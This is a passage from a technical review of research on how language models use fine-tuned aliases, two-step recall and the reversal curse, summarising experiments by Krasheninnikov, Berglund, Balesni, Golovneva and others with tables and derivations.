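Pythia's first training stage also rewarded it for using links, because it included 1,000 correct links and questions that those links helped answer. It is less clear what would happen if a developer fine-tuned an ordinary model on link statements alone.

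The only hint comes from a side experiment that Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe in a footnote. They skipped the first stage and trained only on link statements, with "is" and "is not" in place of the two tags. When asked directly about the name, the model did better on the "is" links than on the "is not" links, but it did no better on them when asked about attributes such as the person's country. Perhaps it had learned who the aliases were but could not yet apply its older knowledge to them. It may instead have treated "is not Darwin" much like "is Darwin" when answering questions about attributes, which would hide any transfer. I lean towards the first explanation, but the footnote gives no figures, so the question remains open.

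The gap between the tags was about as large when Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed all the data into a single stage instead of two. They consider this setup less clean because the two sets of data may affect each other during training.

They also checked that the model can do the task when the link is in the prompt. With a link statement before each question, the model learned to use links with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one, and it did the same for aliases it had never seen.

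The main result also held for books, films and other creative works, although the gap on ordinary questions was smaller. This test used 6,900 works, four questions about each and 30 repetitions.

A third test used no pretrained knowledge. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a very small model from scratch on aliases for the numbers 0 to 99 and on questions about whether an alias's number was in a list of eight. The gap between the tags was small but statistically significant. When they added more training questions for each alias, accuracy reached 99%, but correct links no longer made a difference, presumably because the model could work out each number from the questions alone.

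### Asking for the name directly

Three other versions of the direct question cover what xyz means, what xyz stands for and who xyz is. None of the four versions appears in the fine-tuning data, so the model cannot have memorised the answers in that form. The reliable tag led to higher accuracy than the unreliable one in both stages and for all four versions.

The gap between the tags was considerably larger on direct questions than on ordinary ones. One likely reason is that guessing narrows the gap on ordinary questions. A model can often guess a gender or a region without knowing whom the alias stands for, but it is unlikely to guess a name.

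When a link statement named the wrong person, the model sometimes gave that name, though less often than it gave the right name after a correct link. It never named the person whom the five training answers described. The answers about an alias were therefore never enough for the model to name the person, and the names it did give came from link statements.

The design doesn't measure what share of the old facts carried over. Measuring this would require asking the same questions about the second-stage people under their real names. The closest comparison is the group whose names stayed in place, but the model had trained on five questions about each of those people, which probably raised its accuracy on the sixth.

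### Six ways to order a link statement

The experiments so far put the tag first, then the alias, then the name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried the other five orders. The table shows whether the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unreliable one.

| Order | Example | Direct questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, alias, name | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | Both stages | Both stages |
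| Alias, tag, name | xyz qwerty Cleopatra | Both stages | Both stages |
| Alias, name, tag | xyz Cleopatra qwerty | Stage one only | Both stages, but weaker in stage two |
| Name, alias, tag | Cleopatra xyz qwerty | Neither stage | Apparently in stage two only |
| Tag, name, alias | qwerty Cleopatra xyz | Neither stage | Neither stage |
| Name, tag, alias | Cleopatra qwerty xyz | Neither stage | Neither stage |

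The order of the alias and the name matters most. Training on "Kestrel is Mara Velling" should help with questions about Kestrel, because the model learns to predict the name from the alias, as those questions require. If the name comes first, as in "Mara Velling is Kestrel", the model learns to predict the alias from the name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that it cannot reverse this at test time, as expected from the reversal curse, so this order may not help at all.

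The table compares the tags and does not measure alias transfer itself, so the results for the order alias, name, tag need careful interpretation. Pythia processes text from left to right, so what it learns from predicting "Cleopatra" after "xyz" cannot depend on the tag that follows. It may therefore learn the links equally well with either tag, and the lack of a gap between tags on direct questions in stage two does not show that it failed to learn them. Ordinary questions still showed a clear gap in stage two (p = 4.8 × 10⁻⁸), perhaps because of what the model learns when it then predicts the tag.

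One order with the name first (name, alias, tag) gave an odd result. The gap on ordinary questions was not significant in stage one (p = 0.14) but seemed to appear in stage two, while accuracy was falling both for aliases with the unreliable tag and for aliases the model had never seen. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect a different mechanism, and I would not count this as evidence of transfer.

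### Larger models and larger batches

The second-stage gap appeared in Llama-2-7B and the larger GPT-Neo models, but not in the smaller ones. On the harder data about creative works, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it. One would expect this if the model has to answer from older knowledge, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that only larger models may have some of the facts.

The results for T5-3B, which has a different architecture, are mixed. In the second stage, the gap was clear for famous people but not for creative works. With all the data in one stage, the gap seemed to appear, but accuracy fell during training, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this.

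Batch size is the number of training examples averaged for each weight update. In single-stage training of Pythia-2.8B, larger batches led to lower accuracy overall and a smaller gap between the tags. With about 16,000 examples per batch, nearly the whole data set, the gap effectively disappeared. Pythia-1B showed a similar trend, although it may reverse at a batch size of 32.

### Why would the tag affect what the model learns?

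The model treats the tags differently in the second stage, even though this has no benefit in training because all the links are correct and there are no questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues examine two main explanations, one about how the model learns a link and the other about how it looks the link up later.

The first is gradient alignment. For each training example, the training program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the loss on that example would change with each weight. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Let $g_L$ be the gradient for a link statement, $g_Q$ the gradient for a question about the same alias, and $\eta$ the size of the step. After a plain gradient step on the link statement, the loss on the question changes by approximately

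$$-\eta \, (g_L \cdot g_Q).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on the link lowers the loss on the question. The answer therefore improves even though the model has not trained on the question.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this similarity with the average

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(g(\text{link}_i),\, g(\text{question}_{i,j})\big),$$

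where $n$ is the number of aliases in a group and $k$ the number of questions about each alias. The cosine is 1 for two gradients that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. In a toy model with only two weights, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, so a step on one helps the other almost as much as it could for gradients of that length. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) the cosine is 0, and a small step on one has almost no effect on the other.

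They computed this average for the second-stage links and questions while the model was still in the first stage. It was higher for links with the reliable tag, so the first stage had changed the model in a way that would make a future link with that tag do more to improve answers about its alias. The plain product of the gradients showed the same pattern, but the squared distance between them showed either no difference or the opposite pattern. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the squared distance gave a different result because the gradients for the reliable tag were longer.

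Their suggested explanation for the first stage's effect relies on theoretical work, which holds that training in small batches favours weights where the gradients of different batches agree. Making the gradients agree does little harm when the link and answers fit together, but more when they conflict, so the gradients would end up better aligned for the reliable tag. The theory also predicts that this tendency weakens as batches grow, which matches the shrinking gap. But accuracy in every group fell as the gap shrank, so the batch-size result is not conclusive.

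The alignment measurement supports the view that the difference arises while the model is learning the link, but it does not explain why the tags come to differ in this way. By the approximation above, a link whose gradient aligns better with its questions is more or less a link that improves the answers more.

The second explanation, selective retrieval, is that the difference arises when the model answers. Under this hypothesis, the model stores links with the two tags in slightly different ways. In the first stage, it learns to look up links with the reliable tag because they help it answer the questions, and it continues to do this with the new aliases.

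To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. They ran the fine-tuned model on questions about aliases and trained probes to predict whether each alias had a link statement in the training data and, if so, with which tag. They then tested the probes on aliases not used in probe training, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

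Both kinds of probe failed to find the tag with the standard order (tag, alias, name) but succeeded with the order alias, tag, name. This fits the word-order results, because the tag directly follows the alias in the second order and the model learns to predict it from the alias. But the model also favoured the reliable tag under the standard order, where the probes could not find it. The model therefore probably doesn't work by recalling the tag and then using or ignoring the link accordingly. In a summary of the paper, Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the selective-retrieval hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated".

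A failed probe is only moderate evidence, since the information could be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The result is also puzzling because the model answers better when an alias has a correct link, so something in its activations should differ from those for an alias without one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a modified hypothesis in which the model retrieves links only from where it stores those with the reliable tag, and gets random noise for all other aliases. They find this plausible, but they can't explain why a probe would then fail to tell noise from a real link.

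Another possible explanation is that the model simply learned what the tags mean, something like "is" and "is not". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a related account, in which the model infers how reliable a source is because this explains which of its claims agree with the rest of the training data. Both accounts describe the behaviour reasonably, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues object that the first would not have let them predict it, since no training question rewards the model for applying these meanings to new aliases. The same objection seems to apply to the second.

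### Newer models and the opposite direction

All the models in these experiments are now old and small, with at most seven billion weights. Evans lists the paper among early work on weaker models and considers such work still worth reading for its experimental designs. A brief search in October 2026 found no repeat of the full experiment on a newer model, but it was not thorough enough to rule one out.

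In the closest follow-up, *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people under random aliases. The training had six successive stages, each covering different people. A linear probe could then distinguish aliases from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order, its accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The result also held for more natural aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse". These models evidently retain some trace of when they learned about an alias. But the training data contained only questions and answers, so the experiment does not test whether a link statement gives the model access to older knowledge.

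Neither experiment tests the opposite direction, where a model learns a fact under the alias and must give it under the real name. The data used here could not show this, because a model that learns that xyz was a queen and later says that Cleopatra was a queen may be remembering its pretraining. A proper test would teach the model a fact it cannot already know, such as that xyz once owned a house in Tromsø, and then ask about Cleopatra. If the model answers in two steps, it would have to get from Cleopatra to xyz, so the most useful link statement might be one that puts Cleopatra first.

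## What happens when the alias and the fact are both new?

A model that has never read about Mara Velling must learn both the link ("Kestrel is Mara Velling") and the fact ("Mara Velling works in Tromsø") from fine-tuning, then combine them when someone asks where Kestrel works. Models mostly fail at this if the two sentences come from separate documents and the model must answer immediately. They do better if both sentences are in one document, if they knew the fact before fine-tuning, or if they can write out the link before answering.

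### Chatbots with a second name

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 in *Taken out of context*. They invented seven chatbots with one habit each. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of these habits, then asked 100 questions per chatbot and checked whether the model answered as that chatbot would. The prompt named the chatbot but not the habit, so a model playing Pangolin had to answer in German when asked in English about the weather.

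Acting on a description is harder than recalling it. Suppose a model is trained on text saying that Mara Velling answers every email in Norwegian. The model recalls this description if it answers "Norwegian" when asked which language she uses, and acts on it if it writes her next email in Norwegian. Berglund and colleagues tested recall separately, and even the smallest models learned to recall descriptions about as well as possible. Low scores in the main experiments therefore do not mean that the models failed to learn the descriptions.

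In experiment 1a, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot. The model then acted correctly on at most 6% of questions, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference they attribute to noise in the automatic grading. In experiment 1b, they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. It reached 37% when the training data also contained sample answers from three other chatbots, but these samples did not help without the paraphrases. In the Mara Velling example, the equivalent change would be replacing 300 copies of one sentence about her emails with 300 paraphrases of it.

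Experiment 1c added the aliases. The prompt now referred to Pangolin only by an alias, such as "the assistant made by Latent" (an invented company) or "the assistant with a 64k context window". For each chatbot, another 200 training documents linked such aliases to its name in varied wordings, without mentioning its habit. The model had to connect the alias to Pangolin, and Pangolin to German. Similarly, a model might learn from 300 documents that Mara Velling writes in Norwegian and from 200 others that she is Kestrel, then be asked to write an email as Kestrel.

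The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9%, and most scores were close to zero. Berglund and colleagues still see some transfer, because the GPT-3 models answered most of the Pangolin questions in German with one wording of the prompt. They argue that only out-of-context information can explain this, since nothing in the prompt suggests German.

That is convincing evidence that the models used the training text about Pangolin, but less convincing evidence that they used the link between the alias and Pangolin. A fine-tuned model might start answering in German for any AI assistant it does not recognise. Testing an alias that no document connects to Pangolin would help rule this out. The result also depended heavily on the prompt. In experiment 1b, with a different prompt, the largest GPT-3 model never answered in German, even though the prompt used Pangolin's own name. For the other six habits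 in experiment 1c, only two of the prompts produced any correct answers.

### Two new facts about many people

Balesni and colleagues made such spillover less likely in their experiments on spouses and birth cities, first published as *The Two-Hop Curse*. Their main data set has 693 invented chains of two facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. With so many cities, a model gains little accuracy by favouring one of them.

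The experiment used fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. For 450 of the two-fact chains, the training data included each fact separately and the two-step question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written reasoning, so the models could practise combining facts. For the other 243 chains, the training data included only the separate facts, and the two-step questions appeared only in the test.

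The table restates this experiment and its variants using the Kestrel example. The original questions are about marriages and other ordinary relations, so the results may differ for real aliases.

| Condition | Mara Velling version | Accuracy on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts new, separate documents | One document says that Kestrel is Mara Velling, another that Mara Velling works in Tromsø | Chance level |
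| The same, with written reasoning | The model first writes that Kestrel is Mara Velling | High |
| Both facts new, same document | One document contains both sentences | Above chance |
| Only the link new | The model already knows where Mara Velling works and learns that she is Kestrel | About 20% |

With separate documents and no written reasoning, all four models stayed at chance level. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers, which can reveal a slight preference for the right city even when accuracy is zero. The loss was nearly the same as on answers shuffled among the questions, so these models gave Showing about the same probability as a city from another person's chain.

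A model has to find the spouse in an earlier layer than the city, so Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on marriages using only its lower layers and on birth cities using only its higher ones. Accuracy stayed near chance. If storage order were the only obstacle, the model should have answered about half the questions correctly even without this step, because half the chains would have been in the right order by luck. Two extra training objectives meant to make the model identify the spouse internally also failed, because what it learned about the training chains did not carry over to the test chains.

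### Writing out the link

The same models did well on the test chains when they could write their reasoning first, because writing it put the link in the context. This confirms that they had learned both facts in a usable form, so they failed without written reasoning because they could not combine them.

Models may not benefit from written reasoning without practice. When Balesni and colleagues removed the written-out examples from Llama's training data, it still recalled the single facts but did significantly worse on two-step questions with written reasoning. GPT-4o also did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini here, possibly because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works. In the older chatbot experiments, Berglund and colleagues found that prompts encouraging reasoning did not help significantly. A developer who teaches a model new nicknames should therefore check that it correctly writes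 down whom a nickname refers to.

### Putting both sentences in one document

In another variant, Balesni and colleagues always put the marriage and the birth city in the same training document, in that order. Llama then answered some of the test questions correctly without writing out its reasoning.

The model may have succeeded without combining two facts. When a document mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing, the model can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. A staff profile that reads "Kestrel is Mara Velling. She works in Tromsø" could have the same effect, because "Tromsø" follows both names. The model would have learned the fact under each name, so a correct answer would not be clear evidence of alias transfer, though a developer who only wants correct answers may not mind.

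The result also depends on the text between the two facts. Accuracy hardly changed when Balesni and colleagues inserted details about the couple, such as their heights and love of climbing. It fell when they inserted facts about three other couples and was back at chance with ten, although the loss remained better than chance. A profile of Mara Velling would therefore probably work better than a document that lists the nicknames of everyone at an institute and then lists their workplaces.

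### Why is a new nickname easier for someone the model already knows?

For the last row of the table, Balesni and colleagues linked invented people to real things. For example, they trained Llama on a sentence giving Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language as Scala, then asked it who created her favourite language. Llama had already learned about Scala in pretraining, so only the link was new. Across 17 small data sets, it recalled over 99% of the new links and answered about 65% of direct questions about the real things. Without written reasoning, it answered roughly 20% of the two-step questions, a little under a third of the share it could have answered by combining the facts it recalled.

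This is far from reliable but clearly better than with two new facts. The model was not trained on any two-step questions in this variant, while in the main experiment it failed even after training on hundreds of chains. The result also agrees with that of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose models could use some previously learned facts about famous people under newly taught aliases.

The models recalled the new facts almost perfectly in both cases, so poor learning of those facts cannot explain the contrast. In preliminary experiments, Balesni and colleagues also ruled out differences in learning rate, number of epochs and paraphrasing as the cause. The success with real things surprised them, and they did not explain the difference.

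*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* suggests an answer, using a small network trained from scratch on invented symbols so that pretraining could not affect the results. The network saw every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step training questions. It learned to answer new two-step questions when the second-step fact had already served as the second step in other training questions, with some success even when the first-step fact had appeared only on its own. But when the second-step fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long the training lasted.

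In the Kestrel example, the model first has to link "Kestrel" to Mara Velling and then recall where she works. If she is famous, the pretraining text probably refers to her indirectly in many ways, for example as the leader of an expedition, in passages that go on to mention Tromsø. To predict such passages well, the model has to work out whom they are about and then use a fact about her. When fine-tuning adds "Kestrel is Mara Velling", the new link leads to a fact the model has already learned to use in this way.

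If she is new, the model has learned to produce "Tromsø" only after reading the words "Mara Velling". Recalling her name internally from "Kestrel" may not have the same effect as reading it. In the test chains of Balesni and colleagues, each birth city likewise appeared only in answers to direct questions. This explanation fits both results, but it extrapolates from a network with eight layers, and it is hard to count how often pretraining text required a particular fact as a second step.

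### The half-known case in newer work

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated the test with 1,380 two-step questions about invented people and real things. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B answered 17% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. When the question named the real thing directly, they scored 67% and 66%. So the earlier result of about 20% holds up fairly well, and the models still can't use most of what they know when a question relies on a new link.

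Shi then added a term to the training loss that makes the model's internal state after reading an indirect description resemble its state after reading the real name. For Kestrel, this would mean training the model until "the person nicknamed Kestrel" produces nearly the same internal state as "Mara Velling". Accuracy rose to 49% for Llama and 41% for Qwen, even though the training data contained no two-step questions. The models could therefore learn the links, but ordinary fine-tuning had stored them in a form that the next step could rarely use.

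This method relies on what the model has already learned about the person. Its target is the original model's state after processing the real name, and for an unknown glaciologist that state would contain no workplace. Shi does not test the method when the alias and the fact are both new.

A larger model did only slightly better with ordinary fine-tuning. On a different set of questions, which require a newly edited fact and then one the model already knew, accuracy rose from 30% for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to 38% for the one with 14 billion. Many of the wrong answers named the intermediate entity, such as a country when the question asked for its head of state. The equivalent mistake would be to answer "Mara Velling" when asked where Kestrel works, which would suggest that the model had recalled the link between the names but had not gone on to recall the workplace.

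Shi's results are also relevant when the alias is old and the fact is new. After new facts were inserted with a method called AlphaEdit, models answered only 2–12% of questions that referred to the subject of the new fact indirectly. Cohen and colleagues found at least 86.8% accuracy when they edited a fact and then asked about it under a familiar alias. The two studies use different questions and editing methods, and the way Cohen and colleagues selected their questions probably raised their figure. Still, the gap is so large that models probably do not process a familiar alias the way they process the first step of an indirect question. "Prince Roger Nelson" may work more like another spelling of "Prince" than like a description the model has to resolve. A nickname learned from a few hundred fine-tuning sentences may not become familiar enough to work this way.

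### Adding sentences that map a name to itself

Another proposed remedy changes only the training text. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, point out that the usual training data for two-step recall does not require the model to treat a name it produces as the same thing as that name when it reads it. In the Kestrel example, one sentence teaches the model to produce "Mara Velling" after reading "Kestrel", and another teaches it to produce "Tromsø" after reading "Mara Velling".

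They close this gap with identity statements. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, give the example "The name of Alice is Alice". The corresponding training set for Kestrel would be:

- Kestrel is Mara Velling.
- Mara Velling works in Tromsø.
- The name of Mara Velling is Mara Velling.

A human reader learns nothing from the last sentence, but to complete it, the model has to connect "Mara Velling" as a name it reads with "Mara Velling" as a name it produces. When Lin and colleagues trained a network without such identity statements, it failed completely on two-step questions that it had not practised. Adding the statements let it combine facts that it had learned only singly. The researchers tested the idea on a very simple network and on models built like GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. *Feature Resemblance*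 (2026) proves that a simplified network achieves perfect two-step recall when trained with identity statements and fails when trained without them.

The benefit of identity statements is harder to predict for a large pretrained model, although Lin and colleagues extend their approach to such models. They note that a well-trained language model can already map a name to itself easily. The models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned could surely repeat the name "Hay", yet they failed to get from Russ to Hay's birth city, so a general ability to repeat names is not enough. Identity statements might still help if they train the model on the particular names in its new facts, alongside those facts. One could test this by adding identity statements for half of a group of invented people and then asking the model about everyone by nickname.

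The four models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned on two new facts all date from 2024. Newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro can answer many two-step questions without written reasoning, but Redwood Research tested them on facts they had already learned. A 2026 frontier model that first learns about Mara Velling in fine-tuning might do better than GPT-4o did, or it might fail in the same way because it too would have learned her workplace only in isolation.

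## Does it matter which name comes first in the sentence that links them?

The order probably matters a great deal because of the reversal curse. Training on "Mara Velling is known as Kestrel" teaches a model to go from "Mara Velling" to "Kestrel", but answering a question about where Kestrel works requires going from "Kestrel" to "Mara Velling".

### Invented people, in both directions

The best-known evidence for the curse is in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Some of the team had noticed the problem during the chatbot experiments with Pangolin and its aliases. To study it, the team had GPT-4 invent names and matching descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Each description was meant to fit exactly one person, so it works much like a long alias.

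They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 people whose names always came before their descriptions and 30 whose descriptions always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. They then tested each fact with ten new wordings, and the table shows the largest model's exact-match accuracy.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
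| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, since a model is less likely to reproduce a long description word for word than a name. The zeros are harder to explain this way. The model could describe Daphne Barrington as the film's director when given her name, but it could not name her when given the description.

A model with zero accuracy might still have learned something. If training had raised the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model would still answer wrongly every time. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data, using four sizes of GPT-3 and three training runs for each. None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference. In 11 of them, the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random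 one, perhaps because the model had learned to produce some of the random names after a description.

More data did not help either. With 100 people per group and 100 wordings for each fact, the smallest GPT-3 model still scored 0.0% in the reverse direction. In the chatbot experiments, by contrast, paraphrases made a large difference. Paraphrasing a link statement 100 times presumably does little to teach the reverse direction if every paraphrase puts the same name first.

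### Celebrities and their parents

A second experiment used real names and no fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name a parent 79% of the time. This produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they then asked for a child of each parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity in only 33% of the pairs. For example, it identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

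The scoring behind the 33% is lenient, because a question counts as correct if any of ten attempts was right. The model got ten attempts because it might name a sibling of the celebrity instead. On the other hand, OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which would lower the score. Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so the training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

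Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, so this is only indirect evidence of a reversal curse. But many aliases are in a similar situation. Text about a famous singer may mention her birth name once, after her stage name, and hardly any text puts the birth name first. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even a training set the size of the internet will contain many facts only once or twice, so perhaps in only one order. For well-known names, pretraining text usually includes both orders.

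### Which order does a question about Kestrel need?

Some sentences with "is" cannot be reversed. For example, "Mara Velling is a glaciologist" does not imply that every glaciologist is Mara Velling. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the curse using a relation and its inverse: after learning that A stands in relation R to B, the model should be able to produce A from B under the inverse relation. Two names for one person meet this condition. If Mara Velling's nickname is Kestrel, then the real name of that Kestrel is Mara Velling.

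The next table applies the reversal curse to the two possible link statements. In each column, the fact and the question use different names, because no link is needed when they use the same name.

| Link statement | Fact learned under "Mara Velling", question about Kestrel | Fact learned under "Kestrel", question about Mara Velling |
|---|---|---|
| "Kestrel is Mara Velling" | Trains the direction needed | Trains the opposite direction |
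| "Mara Velling is known as Kestrel" | Trains the opposite direction | Trains the direction needed |

So the link statement should begin with the alias, which is the name the question will use, and end with the name under which the model learned the fact. People tend to write the opposite. A typical biography starts with the full name and adds the nickname afterwards, which would not help the model answer a question about Kestrel.

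This table is an inference, not an experimental result. Berglund and colleagues paired names with descriptions and did not test whether a model could use a reversed link to reach a further fact. The closest test is Krasheninnikov and colleagues' word-order experiment. The model did very poorly on direct questions whenever the alias came after the name. This result supports the left column fairly well, at least for a small model and facts it had already learned, but the experiment did not cover the right column.

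The right order doesn't guarantee success either. In the experiments on spouses and birth cities, the links already ran in the direction the questions needed, and the models still scored at chance. The reversal curse is an additional obstacle, separate from the one behind those failures.

### Why can a model reverse a fact in its prompt?

Language models can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the statement is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues tested this with the same invented people. They put each statement in the prompt, along with three solved examples, and asked the model for the fact in the other direction. Every size of GPT-3 scored 100% on both orders, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% on one of them.

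This shows that the models can apply the rule, but not that they apply it to what they learn in training. When the linking sentence is in the prompt, the model can copy the right name from it, whichever name comes first. Training on "Mara Velling is known as Kestrel" adjusts the weights to make "Kestrel" more probable after "Mara Velling", and that adjustment doesn't depend on whether the model could later produce "Mara Velling" from "Kestrel". Berglund and colleagues offer this as a sketch of an explanation. Wang and Sun offer another, based on how models represent the same concept in different positions.

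*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports the distinction with a controlled experiment on relations and their inverses. It attributes reversal failures to the order of the training text rather than to a misunderstanding of inverse relations.

The difference also limits how much written reasoning helps. A model that has only seen "Mara Velling is known as Kestrel" can't write down whom "Kestrel" refers to, which is the step it needs. It might still find the answer indirectly, for instance by listing glaciologists until it reaches Velling and then recalling her nickname. This seems more likely to work for a famous person in a small field than for an unknown one.

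### Do recent models still fail?

GPT-4 is an old model, and it is unclear how a frontier model from 2026 would do. The newer evidence comes from smaller models. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 invented married couples in one direction, and its accuracy in the other direction stayed around zero. But a result from a model with one billion weights is weak evidence about one that is perhaps a thousand times larger. Researchers were still studying the causes of the curse and ways around it in 2026, which suggests they do not think scale has solved the problem.

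Repeating the celebrity questions would be inconclusive because Mary Lee Pfeiffer became a standard example after 2023, so later training text is likely to mention her son soon after her name. A better test would be to fine-tune a current model on new names in one order, then ask about them in the other order with no written reasoning.

### Writing the link in both orders

The simplest remedy is to include both "Kestrel is Mara Velling" and "Mara Velling is known as Kestrel" in the training text. In the controlled experiment in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, training on both orders made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions.

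But seeing some facts in both orders does not seem to teach the model a general rule that facts are reversible. Berglund and colleagues included a third group of people in their training data, whose facts appeared in both orders, hoping the model would infer that the other facts are reversible too, but it didn't. Golovneva and colleagues found the same with two-word code names. They trained a model on every pair of names in one direction and on half of the pairs in the other direction as well, and its accuracy on the missing half was 0%. Training on reversed link statements for 1,000 nicknames would therefore probably not help the model reverse the link for another nickname.

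A model that succeeds in both directions may still treat the two sentences as separate facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that hide parts of a text and have the model fill them in, so that it also learns to predict earlier words from later ones. These methods improve reversal only when the training makes the model predict the name it will later have to give. Measurements inside the models suggested that they stored the two directions separately. If the same is true when models learn from ordinary sentences linking two names, a developer who corrects a wrong nickname would have to correct it in both orders.

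### Reversed text with the names left intact

Writing a second sentence is easy for a few hundred aliases but not for a whole pretraining set. Golovneva and colleagues automate it by training on every text both as written and backwards. Reversing "Mara Velling is known as Kestrel" word by word gives "Kestrel as known is Velling Mara", which teaches the model a name that nobody uses. In one of their preferred versions, a program finds the names and keeps their words in order, giving "Kestrel as known is Mara Velling". In the other, it cuts the text into random short segments and reverses the order of the segments but not the words within them.

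Reversing the text word by word raised accuracy from zero to 95.8% for two-word code names, but only to 2.0% for five-word ones. Reversing the text but keeping each name intact gave 100% for every length. Golovneva and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights on invented people and descriptions like those of Berglund and colleagues. The table shows how often the model answered correctly when the question ran in the opposite direction to the original sentences.

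| Fine-tuning text | Name from description | Description from name |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Original and reversed, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Original and reversed, random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Keeping names intact helped only when the answer was a name, because the program still scrambled the descriptions. Accuracy in the original direction hardly changed. The method should help with most aliases, since both sides of the link are names. But the program could still scramble an alias that looks like a description, such as "the ice woman of Tromsø", if it does not recognise the alias as a name.

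Another experiment used biographies of 100,000 invented people. After training with names intact, a model could give a person's full name from all six details in the biography 99.0% of the time, but never from the birth date alone. Each biography starts with the name, so the reversed text ends with it, and the model learns to predict the name from all the other details together. A nickname in a long profile might have the same problem. If the model has always seen Mara Velling's workplace, birthplace and degree between her name and "Kestrel", it may not be able to give her full name from the nickname alone. A short sentence containing just the two names should work better.

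The gains were also much smaller in pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights and asked them to name the celebrity child of a given parent. Accuracy on the first attempt was 0.9% with ordinary training and 3.6% with reversed training that used the same amount of computing. They kept names intact in only 5% of the reversed text because finding names takes a lot of computing, so keeping them intact in more of the text might improve accuracy.

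### Why could a sentence with no new information help?

Ma and colleagues try to teach models the missing direction by adding identity statements, but no reversed facts, to the training data. Lin and colleagues had used such statements for two-step recall. Ma and colleagues argue that the statements change which of many possible solutions training reaches, and they prove this for a very simple model.

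The model has one layer and reads two tokens, a name $s$ and a relation $r$. It gives a score to every name it could output:

$$\text{scores}(s,r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,W\,(z_s + z_r).$$

Here $z_s$ and $z_r$ are lists of numbers that stand for the name and the relation, and the matrix $W$ holds what the model has learned. Let $a$ be the name that comes first in a link statement, such as Mara Velling, and $b$ the name that comes second, such as Kestrel. The forward relation $r_+$ is "nickname" and the reverse relation $r_-$ is "real name". The model trains only on going from $a$ to $b$ and is tested on going from $b$ to $a$.

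Ma and colleagues assume that the two relations are exact opposites, $z_{r_-} = -z_{r_+}$, and that the identity relation is zero. They justify this by citing how trained models often represent related words, but these assumptions build some of the meaning of "real name" into the model before training starts.

The margin $h_{[s,r],s'}(W)$ is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong answer $s'$. Many different matrices give the right answer a lead on every training example. An earlier result shows that gradient descent in this model tends towards a solution of

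$$\min_W \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\rVert_*^2 \quad \text{with} \quad h_{[s,r],s'}(W) \ge 1 \ \text{for all training examples and wrong answers.}$$

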